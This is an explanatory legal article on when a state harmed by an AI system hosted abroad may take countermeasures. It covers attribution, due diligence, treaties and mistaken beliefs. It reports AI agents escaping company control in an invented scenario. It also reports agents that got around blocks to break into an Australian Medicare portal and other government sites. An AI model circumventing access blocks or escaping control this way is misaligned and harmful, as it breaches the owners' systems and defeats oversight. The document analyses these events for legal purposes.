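# Countermeasures against states that host dangerous AI systems

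## What countermeasures are and when a state needs one

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law but is excused because it responds to another state's earlier breach. It must stop short of armed force and aim to make the other state end the breach or repair the damage. Traditionally, for example, a state might suspend trade rights it owes to another. States rely on countermeasures because international law has no global police force, as Dias (2024) points out in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*. Apart from the UN Security Council, enforcement falls to each state.

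Governments may consider countermeasures when an AI system in one country causes serious harm in another. Suppose a company in State A runs an AI system on 20,000 chips in a data center. The system's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escape the company's control and disrupt the customs and payment systems of State B. B loses $40 million a day. Disconnecting the data center would cost A $5 million a day, and destroying its chips would cost A $800 million. B lacks the technical means to do either, and only its ally, State C, has them.

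Parts of this invented case resemble real events. From April to June 2022, ransomware attacks paralysed Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and two criminal groups based in Russia demanded $25 million. Costa Rica refused to pay, declared a national emergency and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. Dias concludes that if a state was legally responsible for the attacks, or for failing to stop them, Costa Rica was entitled to take countermeasures. These could have included trying to disable the servers that launched the ransomware.

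### The wrongful act and the excuse

The rules come mainly from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, adopted in August 2001. The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. Their authority rests on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. A summary accompanying the Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) treats the articles as customary law with a few exceptions. But the Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes them as a mixture of codification and "progressive development", so a state can still argue that a particular article goes further than custom does.

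A countermeasure must respond to an internationally wrongful act. Article 2 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* defines this as an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. Omissions matter here because a private company's conduct does not become A's own merely because the company operates there. If A has committed a wrong, it is probably a failure to act that breaches its duty of due diligence (a state's duty to take reasonable steps against activity on its territory that it knows seriously harms other states). The Articles cover only what follows once a state has breached an obligation, so they do not define this duty or any other.

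Under Article 22, if B's response would breach a duty it owes to A, the response is not wrongful to the extent that it qualifies as a countermeasure. The Commission explains in its commentary on the article, in the United Nations' *Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act*, that B is still bound by the duty. B's response is excused only while it meets the conditions for a countermeasure. Once A shuts the system down and compensates B, any further interference by B with A's network is unlawful. A state that relies on this excuse must prove that it applies, and Article 27 leaves open whether that state must pay for material losses it has caused.

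B does not have to respond in kind. It could answer the disruption of its customs systems by not performing an unrelated trade obligation. But the Commission observes in its introduction to the *Countermeasures* chapter that a response connected to the breached obligation is more likely to be necessary and proportionate.

B can invoke this excuse only against A. If the operation ran through servers in a fourth country and breached a duty to that country, B would have no defence for that breach. A foreign business that merely loses service when the data center goes offline has no complaint under this body of law unless it holds rights of its own. In 2008 a tribunal applied that rule to a Mexican tax on soft drinks, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that the North American trade agreement gave American investors separate rights, which a countermeasure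 against their government could not remove. C has suffered no injury, and the Commission left open, in Article 54, whether a state in that position may take countermeasures at all.

### From armed reprisals to countermeasures

Lawyers used to call this kind of self-help a reprisal, and the word covered armed action. The leading early case arose in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, in October 1914, when Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. A German official and two German officers died at the Portuguese post of Naulilaa. German forces then destroyed the fort at Cuangar and several smaller posts on the orders of the governor of German South West Africa. In December, a German expedition captured Naulilaa.

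Germany later defended the attacks as legitimate reprisals, but three arbitrators rejected the defence in 1928. Their award, published as *Arbitrage entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne* (1929), required a reprisal to respond to a breach of international law, follow a warning and be proportionate. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?*, an article on reprisals in wartime, says the defence failed because Germany's response was disproportionate and Germany had not tried to negotiate first. Those requirements still shape the law, but the UN Charter of 1945 ended the part of the doctrine that allowed armed reprisals, and lawyers now mostly use the word "reprisal" for conduct during armed conflict.

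The modern term took hold after a dispute about an airline route. In May 1978 Pan Am resumed flights from the US West Coast to Paris, moving passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France thought the switch violated a 1946 agreement. The United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) records that on 3 May French police surrounded the 727 at Orly airport, and the captain was told to return to London without letting anyone off. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 31 May it also ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris for as long as France kept Pan Am's service out.

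That order never took effect, because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, the day before it was due to start. The tribunal still gave an advisory answer about the order. It accepted that a state may affirm its rights through "counter-measures", within the general limits on armed force. It also found that the American response met the requirements, including proportionality. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted the principle in 1997 in a case between Hungary and Slovakia over the Danube.

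### Other grounds for acting against a host state

A state may take countermeasures against A, the host state, only if A has already committed a wrong. Most of the alternatives do not require a wrong, which matters if A took every reasonable step and the agents escaped anyway.

Retorsion is unfriendly conduct, such as cutting back diplomatic contacts, that breaches no obligation. A state needs no legal excuse for it, so it can use retorsion even if the other state has done nothing unlawful.

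Consent would be the simplest route. If A agrees, C may enter the data center's network whether or not A has done anything wrong. The agreement has to come from the state itself, freely and clearly, so the company's permission would not be enough. Consent to a disconnection also would not cover destroying the chips.

Self-defence is the only one of these grounds on which B could decide alone to use armed force. Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, which in the standard case is itself a wrong by the state that B strikes back at. Lawyers dispute whether an attack by a private group is enough, and it is doubtful that disrupting customs and payment systems amounts to an armed attack.

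The Security Council can order measures, including force, to maintain or restore international peace and security. It does not have to find that A broke the law. Any of the Council's five permanent members can block such a decision.

Necessity is the plea most likely to matter against a host state that has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, B may breach a duty to A if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of A or of the international community. B cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

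The Commission's examples include the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. After other remedies had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn off the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification beyond the extreme danger, and no state protested. B would find necessity harder to establish. Its payment systems are plausibly an essential interest, but its action must be the "only way" to protect them, so the plea would fail if A were willing to disconnect the data center itself, or if B could isolate its own systems in time. The International Court of Justice has also held that necessity is exceptional and that the state invoking it is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

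### Whether the operation breaches a duty at all

B and C need an excuse only if the operation would otherwise breach a duty owed to A. Whether a remote operation that causes little or no damage breaches such a duty often depends on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule that a cyber operation can breach, and about how much harm the operation must cause to breach it.

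*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three groups of states. France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, hold that unauthorized access to computer infrastructure is a violation regardless of its effects. Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule but require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions for a violation. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, takes the same approach. In the third group, the United Kingdom does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty exists yet, and relies on a broad reading of the ban on intervention, which concerns coercion of another state. The United States has avoided a clear commitment, stating only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances". The main views lead to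 different results for A's data center.

| Position | C logs in and only observes | C disconnects the data center | C destroys the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Most Western states, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | No breach from access alone | Probably a breach, as a loss of functionality | Breach, as physical damage |
| United Kingdom | No separate breach of sovereignty | Breach only if another rule applies, such as the ban on intervention | Breach only if another rule applies, such as the bans on intervention and force |

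On the British view, a short disconnection might need no excuse if it does not coerce A's government. France would treat the first unauthorized login as a breach, so C would have to satisfy every condition for a countermeasure before logging in.

A permissive view also makes it harder for the state that holds it to justify countermeasures of its own. Kurosaki's example is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Copying them does not damage the victim's system or force the victim's government to change any policy. A state that requires damage or coercion therefore has trouble calling the theft unlawful, and without an unlawful act it has no basis for countermeasures. B could face the same problem. If it has spent years denying that sovereignty is a rule, it will have to show that the disruption of its customs and payment systems violated some other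 right.

Kurosaki expects customary law to move toward the French and African position, partly because governments now want legal protection for their own AI infrastructure. That may happen, but much of the evidence is declared positions, and Kurosaki concedes that states do not make custom by majority vote. The law remains unsettled as long as the United Kingdom and the United States do not endorse that position. B and C would be safer assuming that a disconnection needs an excuse, since most states that have taken a position would probably consider it a breach.

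State practice offers little guidance. Dias notes that states rarely label countermeasures as such, and it is hard to find one that has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure. She gives the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument as a rare example of explicit reliance on countermeasures, but it deals with economic pressure. The United States has acknowledged offensive cyber operations against Russia in support of Ukraine, and Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, mentions countermeasures by non-injured states as one possible justification for such operations. States probably stay silent partly to protect secrecy, because a government that defends an operation legally also has to admit to it. The guidance for B and C therefore comes largely from older disputes, such as those over air routes and dams, and from governments' published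 positions.

### The conditions in Articles 49 to 53

Under Article 49, B may direct a countermeasure only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to induce that state to stop the wrong and make reparation. The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow B to resume performing its own obligations later. Article 50 bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, or that violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms, which are rules that no state may set aside. B must also continue to respect diplomatic and consular inviolability and any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and A. Article 51 requires the measure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question. Under Article 52, B must first call on A to comply, give notice of its decision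 and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before the last two steps. B may not take countermeasures, and must suspend any already under way, once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can make binding decisions, unless A fails to carry out the settlement procedure in good faith. Article 53 requires B to end the countermeasure as soon as A has complied.

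## When hosting a dangerous AI system is a wrongful act

A countermeasure must respond to an earlier breach, so B must show that A breached an obligation it owed to B. The danger that an AI system poses to B is not enough. In its commentary on Article 2, the International Law Commission explains that whether a wrongful act requires damage or an intention to harm depends on the obligation breached. Under Article 3, A cannot excuse a breach by showing that its domestic law allowed the company's activity, or even barred officials from interfering with it.

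B could argue that the AI system's conduct was legally A's own, that A failed to exercise due diligence over the company, or that A broke a treaty.

### When the system's conduct is the state's own

According to the International Law Commission, an "act of the State" must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group, so an AI agent alone cannot commit a wrongful act on a state's behalf. B must therefore identify the people who deployed the agents or failed to stop them, and link those people to A. The links most likely to matter are in Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11.

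| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | How this could arise in A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries and armed forces | A's intelligence service runs the agents itself |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity | A statute delegates border screening to the company, and the agents disrupt B's customs systems while doing that work |
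| 8 | People or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Officials direct the company to send the agents into B's networks |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A's government endorses the disruption and decides to continue it |

B's argument is easiest if a government body ran the agents. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) relies on this rule to argue that a state that deploys AI-enabled cyber tools is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences. The analogy is imperfect, because the drafters had disobedient officials in mind, not unpredictable software. But B does not need the analogy, because the officials' decision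 to deploy the agents is already an act of A, and B can argue that this decision caused the intrusion.

Article 8 is harder to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it would not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof of "effective control" over the operations. By that standard, A does not become responsible for the company's agents by subsidizing its data center or buying its software. The case is harder if officials order a lawful security test and the agents go beyond it into B's customs network. For people who exceed their instructions, the Commission suggested asking whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly outside it. Nobody has yet had to apply that test to an AI agent, which may pursue its assigned goal by a method that no official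 considered.

A state can adopt conduct under Article 11 after the event. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, they were not acting for the Iranian state. The Court held in 1980 that their continued occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to maintain it. A minister in A who merely praised the company's technology, or declined to condemn the disruption, would not have adopted the company's conduct on A's behalf.

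Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* states that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is true of the typical commercial agent, but not of agents that a government runs itself. In the invented case, the agents escaped from a private company and no official directed them. Unless A's government later adopts the agents' actions as its own, B has to show that A's own failure to act was wrongful.

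### Due diligence over a private company

*Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* (Varga, 2020) explains that a state is responsible for its own failure to control a private actor. The leading case is *Corfu Channel*, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court described every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

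The NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn has worked out what this duty might require online. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* imagines a technically advanced state that ignores repeated requests for help with cyberattacks from its territory. One attack causes an air crash abroad, and the victim state asks for the attackers' servers to be shut down. The analysis finds a breach because all of these elements are present:

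1. The operation is contrary to the victim state's rights.
2. It runs from or through the host state's territory.
3. It would be unlawful if the host state carried it out itself.
4. It has serious adverse consequences for the victim state.
5. The host state knows about it, or should know.
6. The host state does not take all feasible measures to end it.

B can satisfy the first four elements without much difficulty if the data center in A is the source of the disruption. The third element raises the dispute over sovereignty, but B has a good argument on most views because customs collection is a government function. B's losses are large, but CCDCOE warns that seriousness may be hard to show for operations whose effects fall short of those of armed force, and no court has set a minimum financial loss.

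Whether hosting is wrongful will often depend on what the state knew or should have known. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court said that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew, or ought to have known, of every unlawful act there. Suppose the agents escape on Monday and B sends A the technical evidence on Wednesday. A clearly knows from Wednesday. For the two days before, B must show that A should have known, for example because its regulator had already received an incident report from the company. A general awareness that AI agents sometimes break out of their tests would probably not be enough, since the mines in the Corfu Channel were a specific hazard in a specific place.

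The final element is A's capacity to act. The duty is one of conduct, so A does not guarantee that B will suffer no harm. Under Australia's 2017 position, which CCDCOE quotes, a state should take reasonable steps only if it is aware of the wrongful activity and "has the ability to put an end to" it. Disconnecting the data center would cost A an eighth of what B is losing, so A would struggle to argue that the burden is unreasonable. If A orders the disconnection promptly and the agents keep running from copies they have made elsewhere, A has probably met its duty, which would leave B with no breach by A to respond to.

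If A refuses, its breach continues for as long as it does nothing. Crawford explains in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that a continuing wrongful act lasts for as long as the conduct continues and remains contrary to the obligation. If A disconnects the data center on Friday, the omission ends that day, but B may still claim compensation for harm that the delay caused.

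### States that doubt the duty is binding

Not every government accepts that due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. CCDCOE lists twelve states that do, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and four that have called it a voluntary norm or left its status open. Israel sees no widespread practice beyond voluntary cooperation. New Zealand regards the question as "not settled", and Canada is still studying it. The UK government points out that states have called due diligence a non-binding norm, and concludes that their practice does not yet support a customary rule for cyberspace.

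Supporters of the duty can reply that the Corfu Channel rule concerns territory, whatever the technology, so nobody needs to prove a separate rule for cyberspace any more than for each new kind of weapon or pollutant. That seems the better reading of the judgment, which stated the duty in general terms. The British argument still has force, because governments that now call the duty binding agreed in the UN to texts saying only that states "should" behave this way.

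Because states disagree about the duty, A might deny owing it, and B would then have to defend its countermeasure on a contested rule as well as contested facts. If B itself doubts that the duty exists, it faces the same difficulty as a state that has denied that sovereignty is a rule.

### Whether a breach requires intent

An AI agent may intrude on another state's systems without being told to. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), a post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem gives the example of a state that uses an AI model to defend itself against external threats. Without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She asks whether breaching the obligations that protect sovereignty requires intent or another mental element.

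The general law of state responsibility does not itself require intent. The International Law Commission writes that, unless the particular obligation has a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". It gives genocide as an example of an obligation with such an element, because the definition includes an intent to destroy a group. Just Security applied the same approach to Ukrainian drones that entered the airspace of the Baltic states. It considered the incursions attributable to Russia because they would not have happened but for Russian actions, and argued that Russia's intent mattered only if the rule in question required it.

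Marques argues that AI will push the law toward objective tests. Investigators often cannot reconstruct why a machine-learning system did something, so a rule based on intent would depend on information that may not exist. He would instead ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the state deployed the system. A state that skipped testing or supervision could not treat predictable misbehaviour as an accident. The chain of causation might break only if an outsider manipulated the system in a highly sophisticated or unprecedented way. Marques draws mainly on the law of armed force, where states already look at scale and effects, and it is less certain that governments would accept foreseeability as the test for every cyber intrusion.

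Whether the state has committed a wrongful act may depend on the rule. If a violation of sovereignty requires only an unauthorized intrusion with the necessary effects, van Benthem's state committed one by deploying the model. The ban on intervention is less likely to cover an accident, because it requires coercion, which many lawyers understand as an attempt to force a government to make a particular choice. A state might also plead force majeure, the excuse for unforeseen events beyond a state's control that make it materially impossible to comply. Under Article 23, that plea is unavailable to a state that assumed the risk of the situation, and B would say that anyone who releases an autonomous agent onto the internet has assumed that risk.

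The system's lack of instructions matters less when the agents belong to a private company. Due diligence concerns what A's officials knew and did. B must prove that they knew or should have known, but not that the company or its agents meant any harm.

### The Medicare incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test in which a model had to find figures on Australian spending on medicines. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), the agent met blocks, looked for ways around them, reached non-public files and wrote files to the internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and described the information involved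 as aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after that. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the message went to a general public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company apologized six days later and said it had wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. Its agents had also breached sites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department.

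To justify countermeasures against the United States, where OpenAI is based, Australia would have had to rely on due diligence. Nothing in these accounts suggests that American officials instructed the company or controlled the test, and the US government has not adopted the intrusion as its own. Australia regards due diligence as a binding duty, but the United States appears on neither of CCDCOE's lists and could contest the rule itself.

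It is harder to show what the US government knew. Reporting has concentrated on OpenAI and on Canberra, where emails and texts reveal delays and worries, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has not established when anyone in the US government learned of the intrusion. OpenAI learned of it on 11 August, but a private company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's. Nor does the knowledge of the OpenAI employees who, according to press reports cited by Stone, had warned months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly.

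American officials later had warnings of the general risk. On 16 July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it said an autonomous agent system had carried out "end to end". OpenAI confirmed a few days later that its models were responsible (Hendrix 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). The disclosure came four weeks after the Medicare intrusion, so it cannot show that the United States should have known about that intrusion on 18 June. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website over the summer. Even if officials noticed at the time, they would have learned of an attempt on their own site, not of one in Australia.

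Another incident took place in the spring, before the Medicare intrusion, but came to light later. A group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to a September report that van Benthem cites. Anthropic also reported its fourth incident with an early version of its Claude model in September. These disclosures would make it harder for the United States to claim ignorance if similar intrusions continued and another government asked for help, but they do not prove that the United States knew of a particular operation in June.

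The other elements are also weak. The access alone would violate sovereignty on the French view that Kurosaki describes, but most Western states require more than access, and the portal apparently kept working. Access to aggregate statistics is much less serious than an air crash or a paralysed customs service. No one has suggested that the agent was still in the portal when Australia learned of it on 10 September, so there was no continuing operation for the United States to stop. On the public evidence, Australia cannot show a breach by the United States.

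Albanese's public response was consistent with that. He complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He also said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Criminal law can apply to the company without proof of what its government knew. A state considering countermeasures also faces a practical difficulty because, as Stone points out, AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did. The victim may not learn of an intrusion until the company chooses to disclose it.

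### Breach of a binding treaty

A treaty can give a state a firmer basis for countermeasures than custom, since the host state cannot easily deny a duty it accepted in writing. A treaty can also remove the need to prove harm. The International Law Commission gives the example of a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state breaches it by failing to pass the law, even if no other party has suffered damage. A treaty requiring governments to license large AI systems could work the same way, and such treaties have been proposed.

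Existing treaties offer less. In the air crash scenario, CCDCOE points to the 1971 Montreal Convention on the safety of civil aviation. A party with reason to believe that someone will commit an offence under the convention must pass relevant information to the states it considers likely victims. This duty would matter if the escaped agents threatened air traffic control, but not if they threatened payment systems.

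The Council of Europe adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call it the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but note that it does not specifically address AI's potential existential risk. The convention's drafters deliberately kept its principles general. To rely on the convention, B would have to show that it was in force between A and B, and identify an obligation in it precise enough for A to have broken.

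The treaty also limits what B can demand. If A has failed to share information, B may press A to share it. That breach would not justify disconnecting 20,000 chips unless A also had a duty to shut the system down. States may also agree on their own remedies in a treaty. Under Article 55, such special rules displace the general law of responsibility to the extent that they cover the same matters.

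### Why a feared breach is not enough

Suppose B learns that the company in A is about to run a powerful system with weak safeguards, but the system has not escaped. B has a strong reason to act early, because after an escape there may be nothing left to disconnect. But a countermeasure under Article 49 is meant to make a state meet the obligations that follow from its wrongful act, and those obligations do not arise until there is a breach.

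Article 14 makes this difficulty worse for duties of prevention. Under the text adopted by the International Law Commission, a breach of an obligation to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs". An earlier version, introduced by the Commission's special rapporteur, Roberto Ago, and included in a 1978 United Nations record, said more directly that there was no breach unless the event took place following a lack of prevention. On this approach, A may behave recklessly for months without breaching a duty to prevent cross-border harm, as long as B suffers no such harm.

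The International Court of Justice applied the rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia. It held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, but that the duty to act begins as soon as the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A state can therefore have a duty to reduce a danger before others can establish that it has breached that duty.

An argument by Druzin and colleagues would place the breach earlier. They contend that the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against potentially irreversible harm, is a general principle of international law. They argue that this principle and the right to life together already oblige states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, the wrongful act is A's failure to regulate, and it is complete before any agent escapes.

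The argument for finding a breach before any harm occurs is strongest where the harm, such as extinction, would leave no victim able to respond. Environmental law also contains duties that a state can breach without causing damage. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had violated its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road along the San Juan River, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant cross-border harm. Those who would apply this reasoning to other global dangers can also draw on the Court's 2025 climate opinion.

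Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal meaning of the precautionary principle is still debated and that scientists do not agree on whether AI poses an existential threat. A duty to regulate also leaves a state some choice in how it regulates. If A licenses large systems and inspects data centers, B cannot establish a breach merely by showing that it would have preferred stricter rules. Human rights duties, including those based on the right to life, protect individuals, and A does not owe them to B alone. Whether B could enforce them therefore depends on the rules for obligations owed to many states.

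Before an escape, B's most promising claim is that A breached a specific duty to assess the danger, notify neighbours or consult them. Courts have recognized such duties mainly in environmental disputes, and extending them to AI would be new. Even if B succeeded, its countermeasure would have to aim at getting A to perform that duty. Destroying the chips would go far beyond that. To address the danger itself, B would have to rely on necessity or retorsion.

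### Broken pledges

Governments have so far dealt with much of the risk through voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) covers the executive order of the same day, which directed US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI. A company that abandons the accord's commitments breaks a promise to its own government, but this does not put the United States in breach of an obligation to any other state.

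The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to an agreement between states, because six countries signed it on 9 November 2026 along with ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common risk limits. The signatories include France and Canada but not the United States. If Canada failed to send an alert, France could complain or reduce its cooperation, but it could not suspend a treaty obligation to Canada in response, because a political pledge creates no legal obligation that Canada could breach.

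A government can bind itself without signing a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests, because it had made them intending to be bound. A head of government who publicly and unconditionally promised to shut down any escaped AI system might create an obligation in the same way. Wording such as "voluntary" or "where appropriate" is strong evidence that a government did not intend to be bound.

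Pledges can still affect a due diligence claim. Just Security describes non-binding norms as complements to the law that recommend good practice. If A has endorsed outside testing as a sensible precaution, it will struggle to argue that testing was an unreasonable burden. An incident alert could matter even more, because it would give A's officials actual knowledge of the escape and give B a date from which to measure their inaction.

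## Acting on a mistaken belief about the host state

Suppose B disconnects A's data center for ten days, at a cost to A of $50 million. An investigation then finds that A had breached no obligation. B honestly believed it had, on evidence that would have convinced most governments. Under the prevailing view, B has still committed an internationally wrongful act, because A had done nothing wrongful that could justify a countermeasure.

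### The own-risk rule

The International Law Commission (2001) wrote in its commentary on Article 49 that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the other state's conduct proves unfounded. The test is objective, so it depends on what A did, not on what B believed. The Commission treated the other excuses in the Articles the same way, so B could not rely on necessity instead if the danger did not exist.

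Governments took a similar position long before 2001. At the 1930 Hague conference on codifying international law, every state that answered the question regarded an earlier wrongful act as indispensable. The tribunal in the 1978 air route dispute wrote that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States", but the Commission rejected the reading that a state's own assessment is enough. It pointed out that the tribunal had found an actual breach by France and had not decided whether an unjustified American belief in one would have sufficed.

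The rule is strict mainly because nobody has to approve a countermeasure in advance. The Commission warned that countermeasures are open to abuse, especially between unequal states. If B's belief were enough to justify a countermeasure, B would judge its own case and A would suffer the consequences of B's error. States can avoid this by agreeing on a procedure. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, need authorization before they retaliate for a proven breach.

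B can lose even if it was right about A. In the Mexican soft drinks case, the tribunal called a prior breach "an absolute precondition" of countermeasures. It had no jurisdiction over the United States, so it could not determine whether the United States had broken the trade agreement. According to *Countermeasures*, Mexico's defence failed on this point too, because Mexico had not established a prior breach.

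The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also follows the strict rule. It expects a state to assess evidence as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, but a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state commits a wrongful act itself, however reasonable its assessment was. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave a similar warning in a 2016 speech and said this risk was one reason not to take countermeasures lightly.

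### The argument for excusing a reasonable mistake

The argument for a more lenient rule begins with the speed of cyber operations. Finland has observed that a state may be able to attribute a hostile operation only after it has ended, although countermeasures should normally be taken while the wrongful act continues. Dias accepts that many people will share this concern but maintains that a state must attribute the operation before taking countermeasures.

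In the invented case, strict liability would not deter a careful government from defending itself, contrary to a related objection. Each day of disconnection saves B $40 million if A is responsible, and B owes A $5 million a day if A is not. On money alone, B can expect to gain by acting whenever it is more than about 11 percent sure that A is responsible. Liability on that scale might not deter a reckless government either.

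The comparison with self-defence is a better argument for leniency. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake, and several governments, including the United Kingdom, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* likewise accepts self-defence if a state reasonably determined, from the information available at the time, that an armed attack had occurred or was about to occur. It seems odd to excuse a missile strike based on a reasonable mistake but not a disconnection based on one.

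However, the rule for self-defence is unsettled. In 2003 the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that attacks on Iranian oil platforms were self-defence. It found insufficient evidence that Iran was responsible for earlier attacks on shipping, and held that the test of necessity was objective and left the United States no discretion. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested a narrow excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot defensive reactions, when a state has no time to deliberate. Unlike a ship's crew, which may have only minutes to decide, B has already watched its customs system fail for several days and usually has time to telephone A.

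A compromise would excuse B's reasonable mistake but make B pay for the damage. Article 27 could allow this, because it leaves compensation open even when an excuse applies. A would recover its $50 million but could not treat B as a wrongdoer. This may be fairer to a careful government than the present rule, but states would first have to accept the excuse, which the Commission's commentary does not support.

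Dias notes suggestions that good faith might still be a mitigating factor in assessing a state's responsibility. It would probably do little to reduce the compensation B owes, which depends on A's loss, not B's motives. It could have more effect on how severely A may respond, because the gravity of the wrong is a factor under Article 51.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an error that nearly led to an armed boarding. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The episode involved military power, not countermeasures, but B's analysts could make the same kind of error.

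Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the claim look conventional. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

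CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the error "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

The case shows a problem with excusing reasonable mistakes. The analyst who did not check the chatbot's answer acted unreasonably, but an officer who trusted the resulting report because it was in the usual format might have acted reasonably. Under the rules on attribution, the conduct of both counts as the conduct of the state they work for. B should therefore not be excused because its minister reasonably trusted a report that another official produced carelessly. CNN found no single standard across the US military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated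 information. A government without such a standard would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable.

### Mistakes B could make

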